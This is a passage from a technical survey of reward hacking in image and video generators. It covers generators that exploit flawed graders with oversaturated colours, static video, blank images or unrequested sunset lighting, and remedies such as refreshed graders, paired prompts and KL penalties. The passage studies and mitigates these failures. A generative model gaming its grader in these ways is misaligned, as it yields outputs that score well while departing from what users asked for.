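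$$\Delta_t = \tanh(x_{t+1}-x_t)$$

The difference is zero wherever nothing changes, and the hyperbolic tangent limits the effect of very large changes. The grader then learned to score original clips above the copies with less motion. With only these training pairs, a generator could have earned high scores by shaking the picture, so the pairs also included clips with fake motion, made by shifting and distorting each frame at random.

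This training made the grader good at detecting motion but worse at judging quality, and its correlation with human ratings fell to 0.40. Adding a penalty for departing from the original grader's rankings raised the correlation to 0.57, and the new grader still scored the original edit highest in every test case. When the researchers trained UniVideo with the new grader, the amount of motion changed by only 1%.

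### When a correct critic passes on its habits

In all these cases, training exploits incorrect scores. A generator can also pick up unwanted habits from a critic that diagnoses every error correctly, if the critic returns more than a numerical score. Li, Chen and colleagues, whose critic detected the missing monkey in the opening example, studied how this happens.

The method was self-distillation, in which a generator learns from a copy of itself that has extra information. If the picture for "four brown monkeys" shows only three, the critic writes a longer, improved prompt. The copy, called the teacher, receives the improved prompt, while the generator, called the student, receives the original. Both predict how to denoise the same noisy version of the failed picture, and training moves the student's prediction towards the teacher's. The aim is for the student to get the count right without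 the improved prompt.

The improved prompt has to differ from the original, or the teacher and student would make the same prediction and the student would learn nothing. But the original already specifies four monkeys, and in all 1,341 of the first-round errors that Li, Chen and colleagues examined, the critic's correction repeated words already in the prompt. The critic therefore expands the whole description. Prompts grew from a median of 10 words to between 22 and 25, and 59% to 74% of the rewrites added a setting or lighting that the original didn't include. In the monkey example, the critic put the family on a mossy log at sunset.

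To see what the student learns from this, let $v(p)$ be the teacher's prediction for a prompt $p$. Four prompts are needed:

- $c$ is the user's prompt, "four brown monkeys".
- $h$ is the user's prompt with the observed error, "three brown monkeys".
- $r$ is the critic's rewrite, with four monkeys on a log at sunset.
- $\tilde r$ is the same rewrite with three monkeys.

The training signal is $v(r)-v(c)$, which splits into

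$$v(r)-v(c) = \big[v(r)-v(\tilde r)\big] - \big[v(c)-v(h)\big] + \big[v(\tilde r)-v(h)\big]$$

The first two brackets both describe the change from three monkeys to four, once in the critic's wording and once in the user's. They have opposite signs, so they largely cancel. The last bracket compares two descriptions of the same faulty picture, so it contains only the log, the sunset and the change in style. The student therefore mostly learns the rewrite.

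Measurements on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium support this. At the high noise levels where layout forms, only 5.7% of the signal's energy (its squared size) lay in the direction of the correction when measured using the critic's wording.

One remedy is to subtract the prediction for $h$ instead of $c$. The signal is then $v(r)-v(h)$, the sum of the first and last brackets. This recovers the correction but also keeps the whole rewrite. Li, Chen and colleagues call this the cross-author pair because a critic wrote one prompt and a user wrote the other.

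To make the effect easy to measure, the researchers told the critic to describe every scene in warm sunset light. This hardly changed its diagnoses. In a check on another generator, its pass-or-fail decisions matched the ordinary critic's about 99% of the time. Before training, 2.2% of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had sunset light. With a frozen teacher, both the simple method and the cross-author pair had raised this above 80% by the fifth round. When the researchers replaced the pair's teacher with the current student after each round, the share reached 98% within two rounds. Each new teacher already tended to add sunset light, and the student learned this tendency along with the critic's next additions.

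A prompt-accuracy score can miss this completely. With the generator Qwen-Image-2512, the cross-author pair raised the score on GenEval2, GenEval's successor, from 31.8 to 37.6, even though 98.6% of the images turned into sunsets. GenEval2 checks the requested objects and their properties but doesn't penalise unrequested lighting.

This can happen even when no one has planted a habit. In one run with a strong rewrite signal, the ordinary critic mentioned warm light in only 4.5% of its rewrites, but 25.9% of the trained generator's images had sunset light. Random mistakes were much less harmful. When Li, Chen and colleagues replaced half of the critiques with ones written for other prompts, their method's score fell from 30.9 to 28.4 and no new style appeared. Mismatched critiques partly cancel out, as random grading errors do.

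### Paired prompts that isolate the correction

Their method, Hindsight Twins, uses only the first bracket. The critic writes its description with an empty slot for the failed phrase, and the system fills the slot once with the correction and once with the observed error. The two prompts therefore contain the same log and sunset, and subtracting one prediction from the other removes most of their effect. At noise level $t$, the student's target is

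$$v^\star = v(c) + 2\lambda t\,\big[v(r)-v(\tilde r)\big]$$

The first term keeps the student close to what the teacher would do with the user's own prompt. The second adds the correction, with strength $\lambda$. The factor $2t$ gives more weight to high noise levels, where the correction is most reliable. If the critic accepts a picture, the target is $v(c)$.

Text encoders let each word affect how the model represents the others, so changing "three" to "four" can slightly alter the representation of "sunset" even though both prompts contain that word. The subtraction then leaves a trace of "sunset". To prevent this, the method copies the representations of all words outside the slot from one prompt to the other. In a test with the generator FLUX.2-klein and the sunset critic, leaving out this step raised the share of sunsets from 2.0% to 4.7% and cut the share of plain backgrounds from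 62% to 15%.

With the full method and the sunset critic, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval2 score rose from 19.6 to 30.2. Sunset light appeared in 2.4% of its images, almost the same share as before training. Asking the critic for shorter rewrites worked less well. Under stricter rules about adding details, the simple method still produced sunsets in 75.5% of images, and Hindsight Twins lost part of its gain. The extra description seems to help the teacher express the correction, as long as the subtraction removes that description from the target.

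The advantage was clearest in longer training. The table shows GenEval2 scores over twelve rounds, using weights averaged over the course of training.

| Generator | Before training | Method | 6 rounds | 9 rounds | 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 31.8 | Cross-author pair | 46.8 | 48.6 | 44.3 |
| | | Hindsight Twins | 53.0 | 55.3 | 56.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 19.6 | Cross-author pair | 29.1 | 30.0 | 29.3 |
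| | | Hindsight Twins | 30.7 | 31.4 | 29.7 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 23.5 | Cross-author pair | 27.3 | 30.5 | 29.3 |
| | | Hindsight Twins | 25.4 | 30.6 | 31.4 |

Hindsight Twins kept improving on two of the three generators, while the cross-author pair declined after round nine on all three. On Stable Diffusion, the third, both methods declined, and the final gap of 0.4 is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Qwen-Image was tested on the same prompts it trained on, but in a shorter experiment with separate training prompts, four rounds still raised its score from 31.8 to 49.0, so most of the gain doesn't depend on having seen the prompts.

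The method also left some drift in style. With the ordinary critic, the share of Stable Diffusion images with plain backgrounds rose from 62% to 76% after six rounds and 83% after nine. Li, Chen and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the rival methods filled plain backgrounds with scenery. But no prompt specified this change, and it resembles the simple, object-centred scenes that Hong and colleagues got from their detector. In both cases, the grader's score depends mainly on the requested objects.

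### Symptoms and first remedies

Developers can easily recognise many of these faults by comparing current images with earlier ones for the same prompts. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists others, including grid patterns, blank images and gigantic lettering. The table matches common symptoms with their most likely causes. A symptom can have several causes, so its remedies are starting points.

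| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Oversaturated colours or a glossy look | A preference grader overrates vivid images | Add a grader for realism and strengthen the KL penalty against the original generator |
| Extra limbs, merged or distorted objects | None of the graders checks structure | Test the graders on clean and malformed pairs, then add one such as ArtifactReward |
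| Simple scenes with plain backgrounds | The grader checks only the requested objects | Add a grader for overall quality and track the share of plain backgrounds |
| Nearly identical images for one prompt | The generator has settled on a few high-scoring patterns | Return to an earlier checkpoint and strengthen the KL penalty |
| Oversized or unnatural lettering | A text-accuracy score ignores the rest of the image | Add a quality grader and limit the weight of the text score |
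| Slow or frozen video | The grader rewards similar frames or scores frames one at a time | Measure motion separately and train the grader on clips with held frames |
| Flickering or shaking video | The motion score can't tell real motion from random change | Stop using that score until it ranks clips with fake motion below real ones |
| The same unrequested lighting or scenery across many prompts | The generator is learning from a critic's rewritten prompts | Use paired prompts that differ only in the correction |
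| The training score rises while unrelated measures fall | The generator is exploiting a weak grader | Return to an earlier checkpoint and replace or drop the grader |
| The spread of scores shrinks | The images have become alike, the grader is saturated, or most images are now good | Inspect several images per prompt and score them with a second grader |

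## Updating the grader as the generator changes

Several of these remedies replace one fixed grader with another, which will also become outdated as the generator changes. Refreshing the grader instead means retraining it on samples from the current generator, so that it can learn about faults that earlier rounds made common.

In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how soon a grader can need updating. They trained the video generator Wan2.1-1.3B against a fixed latent grader. Over 1,000 steps, the average score rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while VBench's dynamic degree, the percentage of videos with substantial movement, fell from 68 to 28. The grader scored generated videos 0.12 higher than real ones before training and 0.24 higher at the end. In another run, without a loss term that keeps the generator close to real videos, the generated videos blurred after about 15 steps and collapsed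 by step 100.

A developer who refreshes a grader must decide when to do it, which samples to use, who labels them and how to test the result. Long gaps between refreshes give the generator time to exploit the grader's errors, while constant refreshing keeps changing the objective the generator is trained on. The samples should include the generator's highest-scoring outputs, where exploitation appears first, and some older data to preserve what the grader has already learned.

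The labels matter most, because a refresh can correct only the errors that show up in them. In the invented example from the theory, the grader scored glossy but broken images 2.5 and good ones 1.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it predicts that people choose the broken image 73% of the time. If people actually choose the good one 95% of the time, training on their choices moves the good image to about 2.9 points above the broken one. If the grader supplies the labels itself, most of them will repeat the mistake.

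### Dual-IPO: a grader that labels its own training data

In Dual-IPO, Yang and colleagues alternate between updating the generator and the grader, and the grader labels most of its own new data. People labeled only the starting set of 6,000 pairs, judging how well each video matched its prompt, how smoothly it moved and how realistic it looked.

Each round starts with the generator making eight videos for each caption. The grader ranks them, and the best and worst become a preference pair. A round uses about 100,000 pairs, or 800,000 videos if each caption supplies one pair. The generator then trains on the pairs with Diffusion-DPO or a related method that takes separate ratings. Because the DPO loss can fall while the generator gets worse at the preferred sample, Dual-IPO adds terms that directly lower the denoising error on preferred videos and on real ones. The first round raised CogVideoX-2B's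 VBench score from 80.91 to 81.69 with the real videos and to 81.17 without them.

The developers watch VBench and the training loss. If either gets worse, they refresh the grader:

1. The grader compares two videos several times, writing out its reasoning each time, and its most frequent verdict becomes the label.
2. A confidence filter removes doubtful labels.
3. The grader trains on about 20,000 of these labels, mixed with the original human ones.
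4. The developers compare the new grader with human labels that it never trains on, and reject it if agreement is below 75%. They also reject it if the generator's VBench score falls.

Voting reduces random errors but makes systematic errors more consistent. If a grader is right 73% of the time on a pair and its attempts are independent, the majority of five attempts is right 87% of the time. On the glossy pair, 73% of the verdicts favour the broken image, so the majority of five favours it 87% of the time.

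The confidence filter has a similar weakness. For the preferred video $w$ in a pair, it compares the probability under the trained grader with the probability under a frozen reference copy:

$$R(w) = \ln\frac{p_\theta(w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(w)}, \qquad C(w) = P\big(R(w) > Q\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the average of $R$ over the dataset. The filter keeps a pair if $C$ is above 0.5, and the grader's loss weights each kept pair by $C$. A fault that the grader confidently scores highly can pass both the vote and the filter, so only the human labels can correct it.

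The human test in the last step is therefore essential, but its threshold is loose. The larger of the two graders initially agreed with people on 81% of this test, so its agreement could fall by six percentage points after a refresh and it would still pass. Yang and colleagues also describe the test set as both fixed and built from the current generator's videos, which can't both stay true as the generator changes.

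### How much the fourth round shows

The paper's most direct test of refreshing the grader covers a single round. After three rounds, CogVideoX-2B had a VBench score of 82.74. A fourth round lowered the score to 82.33 with the old grader and raised it to 82.91 with a refreshed one. Two partial versions of the refresh gave 82.83 and 82.69, but the paper's text and table differ on which version got which score.

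One would expect this if the old grader had become outdated. But the gap between the two main results is only 0.58 points, and Yang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. The same paper also gives the untrained CogVideoX-5B a score of 81.61 in one table and 82.01 in another. That 0.40-point difference, presumably from separate evaluations, is almost exactly as large as the fall that the old grader supposedly caused.

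VBench also isn't an independent measure, because it triggers the refreshes and helps decide which ones to keep. If the developers discarded any refreshed grader that lowered the VBench score, the one they reported had an advantage over the old grader, which went through no such selection. A stronger experiment would repeat the fourth round several times with each grader and have people compare the videos. The paper includes a human study, but it compares Dual-IPO with the untrained generator, so it can't separate the effect of refreshing the grader from the effect of training the generator.

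Another comparison supports repeated rounds in general. When the researchers kept both the grader and the preference pairs fixed, VBench scores improved briefly and then declined. Because the videos in those pairs were also old, new pairs alone might have prevented much of the decline, even with the old grader.

The gains shrank over the first three rounds, from 0.78 to 0.73 to 0.32 points. With the generator Wan-1.3B, five rounds raised VBench from 84.26 to 88.32. A sixth raised it only to 88.33, although the grader's score kept rising, so updating the grader had not made its score a reliable guide to when to stop. Yang and colleagues advise stopping when VBench and human evaluations level off, even if the grader's score is still rising.

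### Adv-GRPO: reference images as the standard

Mao and colleagues noticed that existing graders gave low scores to many high-quality images. Their method, Adv-GRPO, labels a collection of reference images as good and the generator's images as bad, so it needs no new human judgements.

They trained Stable Diffusion 3 with the Flow-GRPO objective, starting with PickScore as the grader. Another generator, Qwen-Image, supplied eight reference images for each prompt. Whenever the generated images score higher on average than the references, the method retrains the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder to lower

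$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log R(x_{\text{ref}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1-R(x_{\text{gen}})\big)\big]$$

where $R$ is a score between 0 and 1. This is the discriminator's half of the game that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. If the references score 0.4 and the generated images 0.6, the loss is 1.83. Reversing the two scores lowers it to 1.02.

Because advantages are computed relative to the group, retraining the grader helps only when it lowers the scores of some generated images more than others. For example, if oversaturated colour separates generated images from references, the retrained grader should give lower scores to the most saturated of the 16 samples, and the update then favours the others.

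Mao and colleagues also tried two other sources of scores. Text accuracy comes from a text reader, which the method can't retrain in this way, so they combined it with each image's CLIP similarity to a reference. They also built a grader from DINO, a network that learned general visual features without human labels. DINO itself stays frozen, and a small added layer learns to separate references from generated images. It scores the whole image and a random selection of patches, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Training updates this layer ten times for every update of the generator, using the loss

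$$\max(0,\,1-h_{\text{ref}}) + \max(0,\,1+h_{\text{gen}})$$

where $h$ is the layer's output. The loss reaches zero when references score at least 1 and generated images at most −1, so examples that the layer already separates clearly don't affect it further.

Twelve experts compared pairs of images. The table gives the share of comparisons that each version of Adv-GRPO won.

| Score used by Adv-GRPO | Compared with | Property judged | Win rate |
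|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained PickScore | Flow-GRPO with fixed PickScore | Image quality | 70.0% |
| Retrained PickScore | Original generator | Aesthetics | 72.6% |
| Text accuracy and similarity to references | Flow-GRPO with text accuracy | Aesthetics | 85.3% |
| Text accuracy and similarity to references | Original generator | Match with the prompt | 77.6% |
| Retrained DINO layer | Original generator | Aesthetics | 72.4% |
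| Retrained DINO layer | Flow-GRPO with DINO similarity | Image quality | 66.3% |
| Retrained DINO layer | Flow-GRPO with fixed PickScore | Image quality | 93.5% |

The 70.0% and 72.4% figures, which the paper's abstract puts side by side, come from different graders and different opponents. The 85.3% result, the highest for aesthetics, involved no grader retraining, so it is evidence for using references rather than for updating the grader.

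The first row is the best evidence for refreshing a preference grader. The two generators had nearly the same PickScore, 22.78 with retraining and 22.82 without, yet people preferred the first generator's images 70% of the time. According to the paper's appendix, each comparison used 100 questions with three experts per question. Even if only the 100 questions count as independent, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so 70% is well above chance. Retraining didn't fully remove PickScore's bias, since the trained generator gained in aesthetics but lost some image quality compared with the original.

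The Flow-GRPO baseline may also have been easy to beat, because it appears to have had no KL penalty. When Mao and colleagues tested a penalty separately, they raised PickScore only from 21.70 to 21.84 and concluded that such penalties hold training back. But Liu and colleagues used a newer version of Stable Diffusion, and there the penalty barely lowered PickScore. A better-tuned penalty might therefore have provided much of the same protection without retraining the grader.

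The condition for retraining, that generated images outscore the references, is also a crude warning sign. The appendix reports that generated images did so throughout training. If those scores came from the current version of the grader, the condition was always true and retraining was effectively continuous. In the experiment by Su and colleagues, generated videos outscored real ones even before training, so a growing gap is a better warning than the presence of a gap.

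### What references can't teach

A reference label records only which collection an image came from. When Mao and colleagues replaced the references with anime pictures and then with science-fiction pictures, the same method moved the generator towards each style. A grader trained with references from Qwen-Image can likewise learn that model's colours and usual compositions along with its strengths.

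The references also limit how much the loop can improve the generator. Once the generator's images are indistinguishable from Qwen-Image's, the grader can't guide further improvement. If some of the generator's images become better than the references, the grader still trains on them as bad examples. A developer whose generator is already as good as any other would need to use photographs, professional artwork or outputs selected by people as references.

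Within that limit, adversarial training worked better than fine-tuning directly on the references. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3 on them gave a PickScore of 21.60, slightly below the original model's score, and people preferred the adversarially trained DINO version to the fine-tuned one in more than 70% of comparisons. With only 200 references, adversarial training achieved the same DINO similarity to the references as in the full experiment.

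*AdaGen* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses real photographs as references and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. It trains a small network to choose sampling settings, such as guidance strength, at every step of generation. Training the network to optimize FID directly lowered FID to 2.56, but the images still looked poor. Training it with a fixed preference grader produced attractive images that resembled one another. Ni and colleagues then trained a discriminator alongside the network, with five updates of each per iteration, and judged the resulting images both realistic and varied. With the same generator and number of steps, FID was 2.86, slightly worse than when it was optimized directly. They based the visual comparison on examples, not on a human study.

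The discriminator still made errors after these updates. Using it to choose among repeated samples lowered the FID from 2.28 to 1.81 with three extra attempts per image, but with six the FID rose to 1.90. FID also gets worse when images become less varied, so the rise may reflect reduced variety as well as poorer individual images.

### Self-Paced GRPO: new weights for a frozen grader

Self-Paced GRPO addresses saturation by changing the weights of three scores from its grader, Qwen2.5-VL. Li and colleagues, who developed the method, describe the grader as evolving with the generator, but Qwen2.5-VL itself stays frozen. Each score comes from a different prompt: the first covers visual quality, the second adds smooth motion, and the third adds whether the video matches its caption. As the generator learns to meet the easier criteria, the method is meant to shift weight towards the harder ones.

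For video $i$ and criterion $j$, let $r_{ij}$ be the score. The combined score and the weights are

$$\tilde r_i = \sum_j w_j r_{ij}, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{a g_j}}{\sum_k e^{a g_k}}$$

$$g_j = h(\bar r_j - \tau_j) + b\,(S_{j-1} - S_j)$$

Here $\bar r_j$ is the group's mean score on the criterion, $\tau_j$ is a threshold, $h$ is the logistic function, and $a$ and $b$ are settings. $S_j$ is the Hoyer index of the group's $G$ scores:

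$$S_j = \frac{\sqrt{G} - \sum_i |r_{ij}| \big/ \sqrt{\sum_i r_{ij}^2}}{\sqrt{G}-1}$$

The printed formula for $S_j$ behaves in the opposite way to Li and colleagues' description. They write that a high $S_j$ means most samples have similar scores, in which case their rule would raise a criterion's weight when the previous criterion had saturated. But under the formula, four scores of 7 have an index of 0, while scores of 4, 6, 8 and 10 have an index of about 0.10. As printed, the second part of $g_j$ moves weight towards criteria whose scores are more alike. The first part doesn't correct this, because it raises a criterion's weight as its own mean goes up. The code may differ from the printed formula, but a developer who reimplements the method should use $1-S_j$ or the standard deviation, and check that the weights move the right way.

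The VBench results can't isolate the effect of the changing weights, because DanceGRPO used a different grader from Self-Paced GRPO, and most of the gain came with the larger of two Qwen graders. Wan2.1-1.3B scored 79.58 before training, 79.46 after DanceGRPO with VideoAlign, 79.67 after Self-Paced GRPO with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, and 80.22 with the 72-billion-parameter one. With the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1, the total score rose from 81.46 to 82.09. According to the text, aesthetic quality improved for this model too, but in the results table it fell from 65.33 to 60.68.

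A better comparison is with a version trained on the three Qwen scores added together from the start. It scored 3.37 for visual quality, 0.301 for motion and −1.08 for text alignment, while the self-paced version scored 3.50, 0.309 and −0.71. The changing weights seem to have helped, mainly with text alignment. But these scores came from VideoAlign, which Li and colleagues had criticised as biased by content. The 1.3-billion-parameter run also lasted only 150 steps, too few to test whether the method keeps working over a long run.

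Changing the weights can restore useful differences between samples when one criterion has saturated, but it can't make Qwen detect a fault that it misses under all three prompts.

### Instability when both models change

A loop can become unstable even if each refresh corrects a real error. Suppose $s$ is how far an image's colour saturation is from the ideal, and the grader's score for colour is $w$ times $s$. In each round the generator adds $0.5w$ to $s$, and the refresh then subtracts $0.5s$ from $w$ to penalise whatever the generator now overdoes. Starting at $s=0$ and $w=1$, $s$ rises to 1.03 by round three, returns nearly to zero in round six, and falls to −1.02 in round nine. The images keep alternating between oversaturated and undersaturated, and the loop never settles. If something also pulls the generator a fifth of the way back to the ideal in each round, the swings shrink by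 about 11% per round.

Su and colleagues observed a worse outcome, in which a frequently refreshed grader led to collapse. Their grader consists of a small scoring network on top of the generator's own early layers. It trains on real videos, good and poor, as well as on fresh generated ones, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln(1+e^{\,r_{\text{gen}}-r_{\text{good}}})\big] + 0.5\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln(1+e^{\,r_{\text{poor}}-r_{\text{good}}})\big]$$

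The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss with the good real video as the winner. Trained on this term alone, the grader would mostly learn to recognise generated videos. The second term uses human preferences between two real videos, so the grader still learns something about quality once generated videos are hard to tell from real ones. The scoring network trains for up to ten steps before each generator step.

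The table shows what happened with and without further safeguards. The last column averages six VBench measures of visual quality and motion.

| Run | Generator step | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 81.4 |
| Refreshed grader, fixed target score | 300 | 89.7 | 63.8 | 83.6 |
| | 400 | 77.8 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| | 750 | 19.4 | 62.1 | 73.4 |
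| The same, with a higher learning rate | 350 | 83.7 | 62.7 | 82.0 |
| | 450 | 16.7 | 57.6 | 71.9 |
| Full CoRe method | 600 | 86.7 | 64.4 | 84.1 |

With the higher learning rate, the generator went from making lively videos to making nearly static ones in 100 steps. Su and colleagues attribute this to the target score of 0.9. The refreshed grader gave both real and generated videos about 0.55, so the loss kept pushing the generator toward a score it could not reach. CoRe instead compares each generated video with a real one for the same prompt and stops pushing once the generated video scores as high, which happened in 44% of steps. Another term keeps the generated video's features close to those of the real one.

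These changes probably make the loop more stable, but the evidence that they improve quality is weaker. The paper's appendix lists two runs that appear to use the full method. At step 600, they averaged 81.0 and 81.4 across six measures, no better than the original generator. Neither had collapsed, since both still had a dynamic degree above 80. The main run without the safeguards had collapsed by step 750, but the paper gives no results for it between steps 400 and 750 and none for CoRe after step 600.

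Some training instability is unrelated to the grader. When Ni and colleagues increased the number of generation steps from 8 to 32, training became erratic because the sampling settings jumped from one step to the next. Averaging each setting with the previous ones solved the problem, even though the discriminator kept changing. A developer should therefore check the update rule and the learning rate before concluding that grader updates caused the instability.

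*GARDO* (2025) instead updates the reference model for the KL penalty, periodically moving it closer to the current generator so that an outdated reference doesn't hold back improvement. *GARDO* reports less exploitation and more variety on measures not used in training. But as accumulated tilting shows, a moving reference no longer limits the total drift by itself, so any error that remains in the grader can have a larger effect over time.

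### Choosing who supplies the labels

The methods differ in how often they refresh the grader and in what the labels mean.

| Method | When the grader changes | What the new labels say | Test before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-IPO | When VBench or the loss gets worse | Which video the grader itself usually prefers | Human agreement of 75%; no fall in VBench |
| Adv-GRPO with PickScore | When generated images outscore references | Reference or generated | None reported |
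| AdaGen | In every iteration | Real or generated | None reported |
| CoRe | Before every generator step | Good real videos beat both generated and poor real ones | None reported |
| Self-Paced GRPO | Only the weights change | No new labels | Not applicable |

Fresh human labels are the only ones that directly measure true quality on the current generator's samples. Yang and colleagues note that developers of language models such as Llama collect new preferences as the model changes, and they present Dual-IPO as a way to avoid that expense. But going by their figures, new human labels for every refresh would add little to the total cost. A round takes about two weeks on 128 GPUs, or roughly 43,000 GPU-hours if all of them run throughout. Labelling another 6,000 pairs would take 100 person-hours at one minute per pair.

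People can't label images fast enough for a grader that is updated before every generator step. References are more practical there, because the label is known as soon as the image exists. CoRe's combination is sensible for such loops, since the grader keeps learning about quality from old human preferences while learning from fresh samples how the generator's output has changed. People can still label a few hundred current samples every few hundred steps to check whether the grader has drifted.

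Labels from a stronger model, such as those ImageRSI uses to retrain its judge, cost less than human labels but pass on that model's preferences. Labels the grader makes itself are the weakest source for correcting a shared or systematic error, and they are even riskier when the generator and grader share internal representations. They are most useful for making a grader more consistent on judgements it already gets right most of the time.

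### Testing a refreshed grader

A new grader should beat the old one on recent samples before it replaces it. Both should score the same newly labelled pairs, because the pairs on which they disagree show which is better. Suppose they disagree on 80 of 500 pairs, and people side with the new grader on 50 and the old one on 30. Two equally good graders would produce a split at least this uneven about 3% of the time, so the new grader is probably better. Requiring a minimum level of agreement with people, such as 75%, doesn't show whether the grader has improved or got worse.

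The developer should also keep some pairs from earlier rounds to check for forgetting, and some with known faults, such as Hong and colleagues' clean and malformed images or videos with held frames. Otherwise, an updated grader could learn to penalise the glossy lighting in recent images but lose its ability to detect a third arm.

The developer should also check the new grader's scale, because a wider spread of scores gives it more influence in any loop that adds raw scores together. The developer should save the old grader together with the generator from the same round, because if a refresh fails after training has resumed, restoring only the grader would leave it scoring images from a generator that has already changed.

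## When one network generates the images and grades them

A unified model uses shared weights to generate and interpret images, so training it to generate them can also change how it grades them, even if nobody deliberately updates the grader. Developers still have good reasons to let such a model grade itself, and several report large gains.

### Why unified models invite self-grading

Unified models usually interpret images better than they generate them. A model may draw three monkeys for "four brown monkeys" and then, given its own picture, correctly answer that it shows three. *SRUM* and *Learning to Generate via Understanding* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) both start from this gap. If the interpreting branch can detect errors the generating branch makes, its scores contain useful information, even though they come from the same network.

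Self-grading also removes the need to run a second model and, in some designs, to produce the picture before grading it. *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Tong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the design behind Scale-RAE, the main model in the experiments below. Its diffusion network generates latents in the format of SigLIP-2, an existing image encoder. Its language model interprets images from latents in the same format, so it can grade a generated latent without decoding it into a picture.

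Self-grading is already common. *Ask, Solve, Generate* (2026) lists SUDER, SRUM and SILMM among the methods that train a unified model on its own feedback.

### Semantic scores and denoising confidence

A semantic self-score measures whether the picture matches the prompt. The simplest version asks the interpreting branch a yes-or-no question and uses the probability of "yes". Another version gives the branch the picture and computes how probable each word of the original prompt is. For a prompt with $L$ words or word pieces $x_1,\dots,x_L$, the score is

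$$R = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\ln p(x_j \mid x_1,\dots,x_{j-1},\,\text{image})$$

Suppose the prompt is "four brown monkeys", and the word "four" has a probability of 0.3 given a picture of four monkeys and 0.1 given a picture of three. If the other words are equally probable in both cases, the correct picture scores 0.37 higher. Words that are easy to predict from the text alone raise the score of every sample for the prompt by the same amount, so their effect cancels in a group-relative advantage.

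The choice between these versions can affect whether training improves the model. *Read It Back* compared them on BAGEL, an open unified model that scored 84.0 out of 100 on GenEval before this training. Training on the word probabilities raised the score to 89.5. Training on the probability of "yes" lowered it to 83.1, and training on the model's rating from 1 to 5 lowered it to 77.7.

BAGEL's own branch was also a slightly better grader than much larger outside models. With the same word-probability score, Qwen3-VL graders with 30 and 235 billion parameters raised GenEval to 88.3 and 86.8. *Read It Back* explains that BAGEL's two branches learned from the same kind of images, so the interpreting branch suits the pictures it grades. But the two branches may also share misconceptions. For example, a model that has learned the wrong shape for a rare instrument may draw that shape and then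 accept it.

Pan and colleagues used a similar word-probability score to train another unified model, X-Omni. The model's GenEval score rose from 0.68 to 0.81, and its results on three benchmarks improved steadily during training. The training prompts described positions and quantities, which GenEval also tests, so some of the gain may come from training on similar tasks.

Denoising confidence is a different kind of self-score, and it doesn't need a branch that interprets images. Kim and Cho, in *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, call their version SOLACE. The generator finishes a latent, adds fresh noise to it at several levels, and tries to predict that noise. In the notation used earlier, the prediction error is the denoising error $\ell_\theta$ on the generator's own sample, and the score at each noise level is

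$$S = -\ln \ell_\theta(x_0)$$

Halving the denoising error raises the score by 0.69. The error is lower for images that are more probable under the model, so SOLACE in effect trains the generator to produce more of what it was already likely to produce for the prompt.

This raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.71 and its text accuracy from 0.61 to 0.67. In a user study, 40 participants preferred the trained model's images for both realism and match with the prompt. PickScore barely changed, and Kim and Cho acknowledge that their score isn't strongly aligned with human preference. Computing their score with the current generator worked better than using a fixed copy of the original, which gave a GenEval score of 0.69.

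The generator can also exploit the score by producing blank images, because the noise added to them is easy to predict. When Kim and Cho trained on more than 60% of the denoising steps, or generated the samples without guidance, the generator collapsed to producing textureless images.

Applying SOLACE to a generator already trained on PickScore raised its GenEval score from 0.54 to 0.77 but erased about two thirds of the earlier gain in PickScore.

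### Scoring once and saving the results

SRUM avoids grading during training. The model generates its images, its frozen interpreting branch scores them, and the system saves the scores before any weights change. Each relevant region of an image gets a score $R$ between −1 and 1, and the whole image gets a score $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The generator then trains on its own images, and the weight on the denoising error in each region is

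$$\alpha R + 0.5$$

A well-drawn monkey in a well-composed picture can have a weight of up to 1.5. A region with $\alpha R = -0.5$ has no influence, and training pushes the generator away from regions with lower values.

On T2I-CompBench, SRUM raised BAGEL's score from 82.2 to 86.6, or from 84.5 to 88.4 when the model wrote out its reasoning before generating the image. The abstract reports a rise from 82.18 to 88.37, which combines the effects of training and reasoning. A large Qwen model produced these scores. Older automatic measures showed smaller gains, between 1.3 and 3.3 points without reasoning.

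Saved scores stay fixed during training, so updates to the generator can't affect them. But they cover only images from the original generator. A developer who wants several rounds has to score new images and decide whether to grade them with the original weights or the updated ones.

### Testing frozen and shared graders

Chen and Pan tested both options on Scale-RAE, which has about 3.9 billion parameters. They trained adapters (small sets of extra weights) in both the language model and the diffusion network. The language model processes the prompt for the diffusion network and does the semantic grading, so its adapter affects both.

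The grader used the language model with its current adapter in the shared condition and without the adapter in the frozen condition. The generator trained the same adapters in both conditions, so only the grader differed. Chen and Pan repeated the comparison with denoising confidence, using the diffusion network with and without its adapter. They trained each of the four combinations five times, with different random seeds.

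The semantic score was the model's raw score for answering "yes" when asked whether the latent matched the prompt. Training used group-relative advantages with 12 samples per prompt and ran for 2,000 steps without a KL penalty. The update treated the scores as fixed numbers, so the objective did not directly push the grader to score its own samples higher, and any change in the shared grader was a side effect of training the generator.

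Chen and Pan measured quality with three outside graders, HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward. They put the scores on a common scale and averaged them. They also tested the final generators on GenEval, where the original Scale-RAE scores 49.5 out of 100, and on DPG-Bench, which uses long, detailed prompts.

| Self-score | Grader's weights | Change in GenEval (points) | Variety within a group (original = 1) |
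|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Frozen | −7.6 | 0.91 |
| Semantic | Shared | −9.4 | 0.85 |
| Denoising confidence | Frozen | −0.3 | 0.61 |
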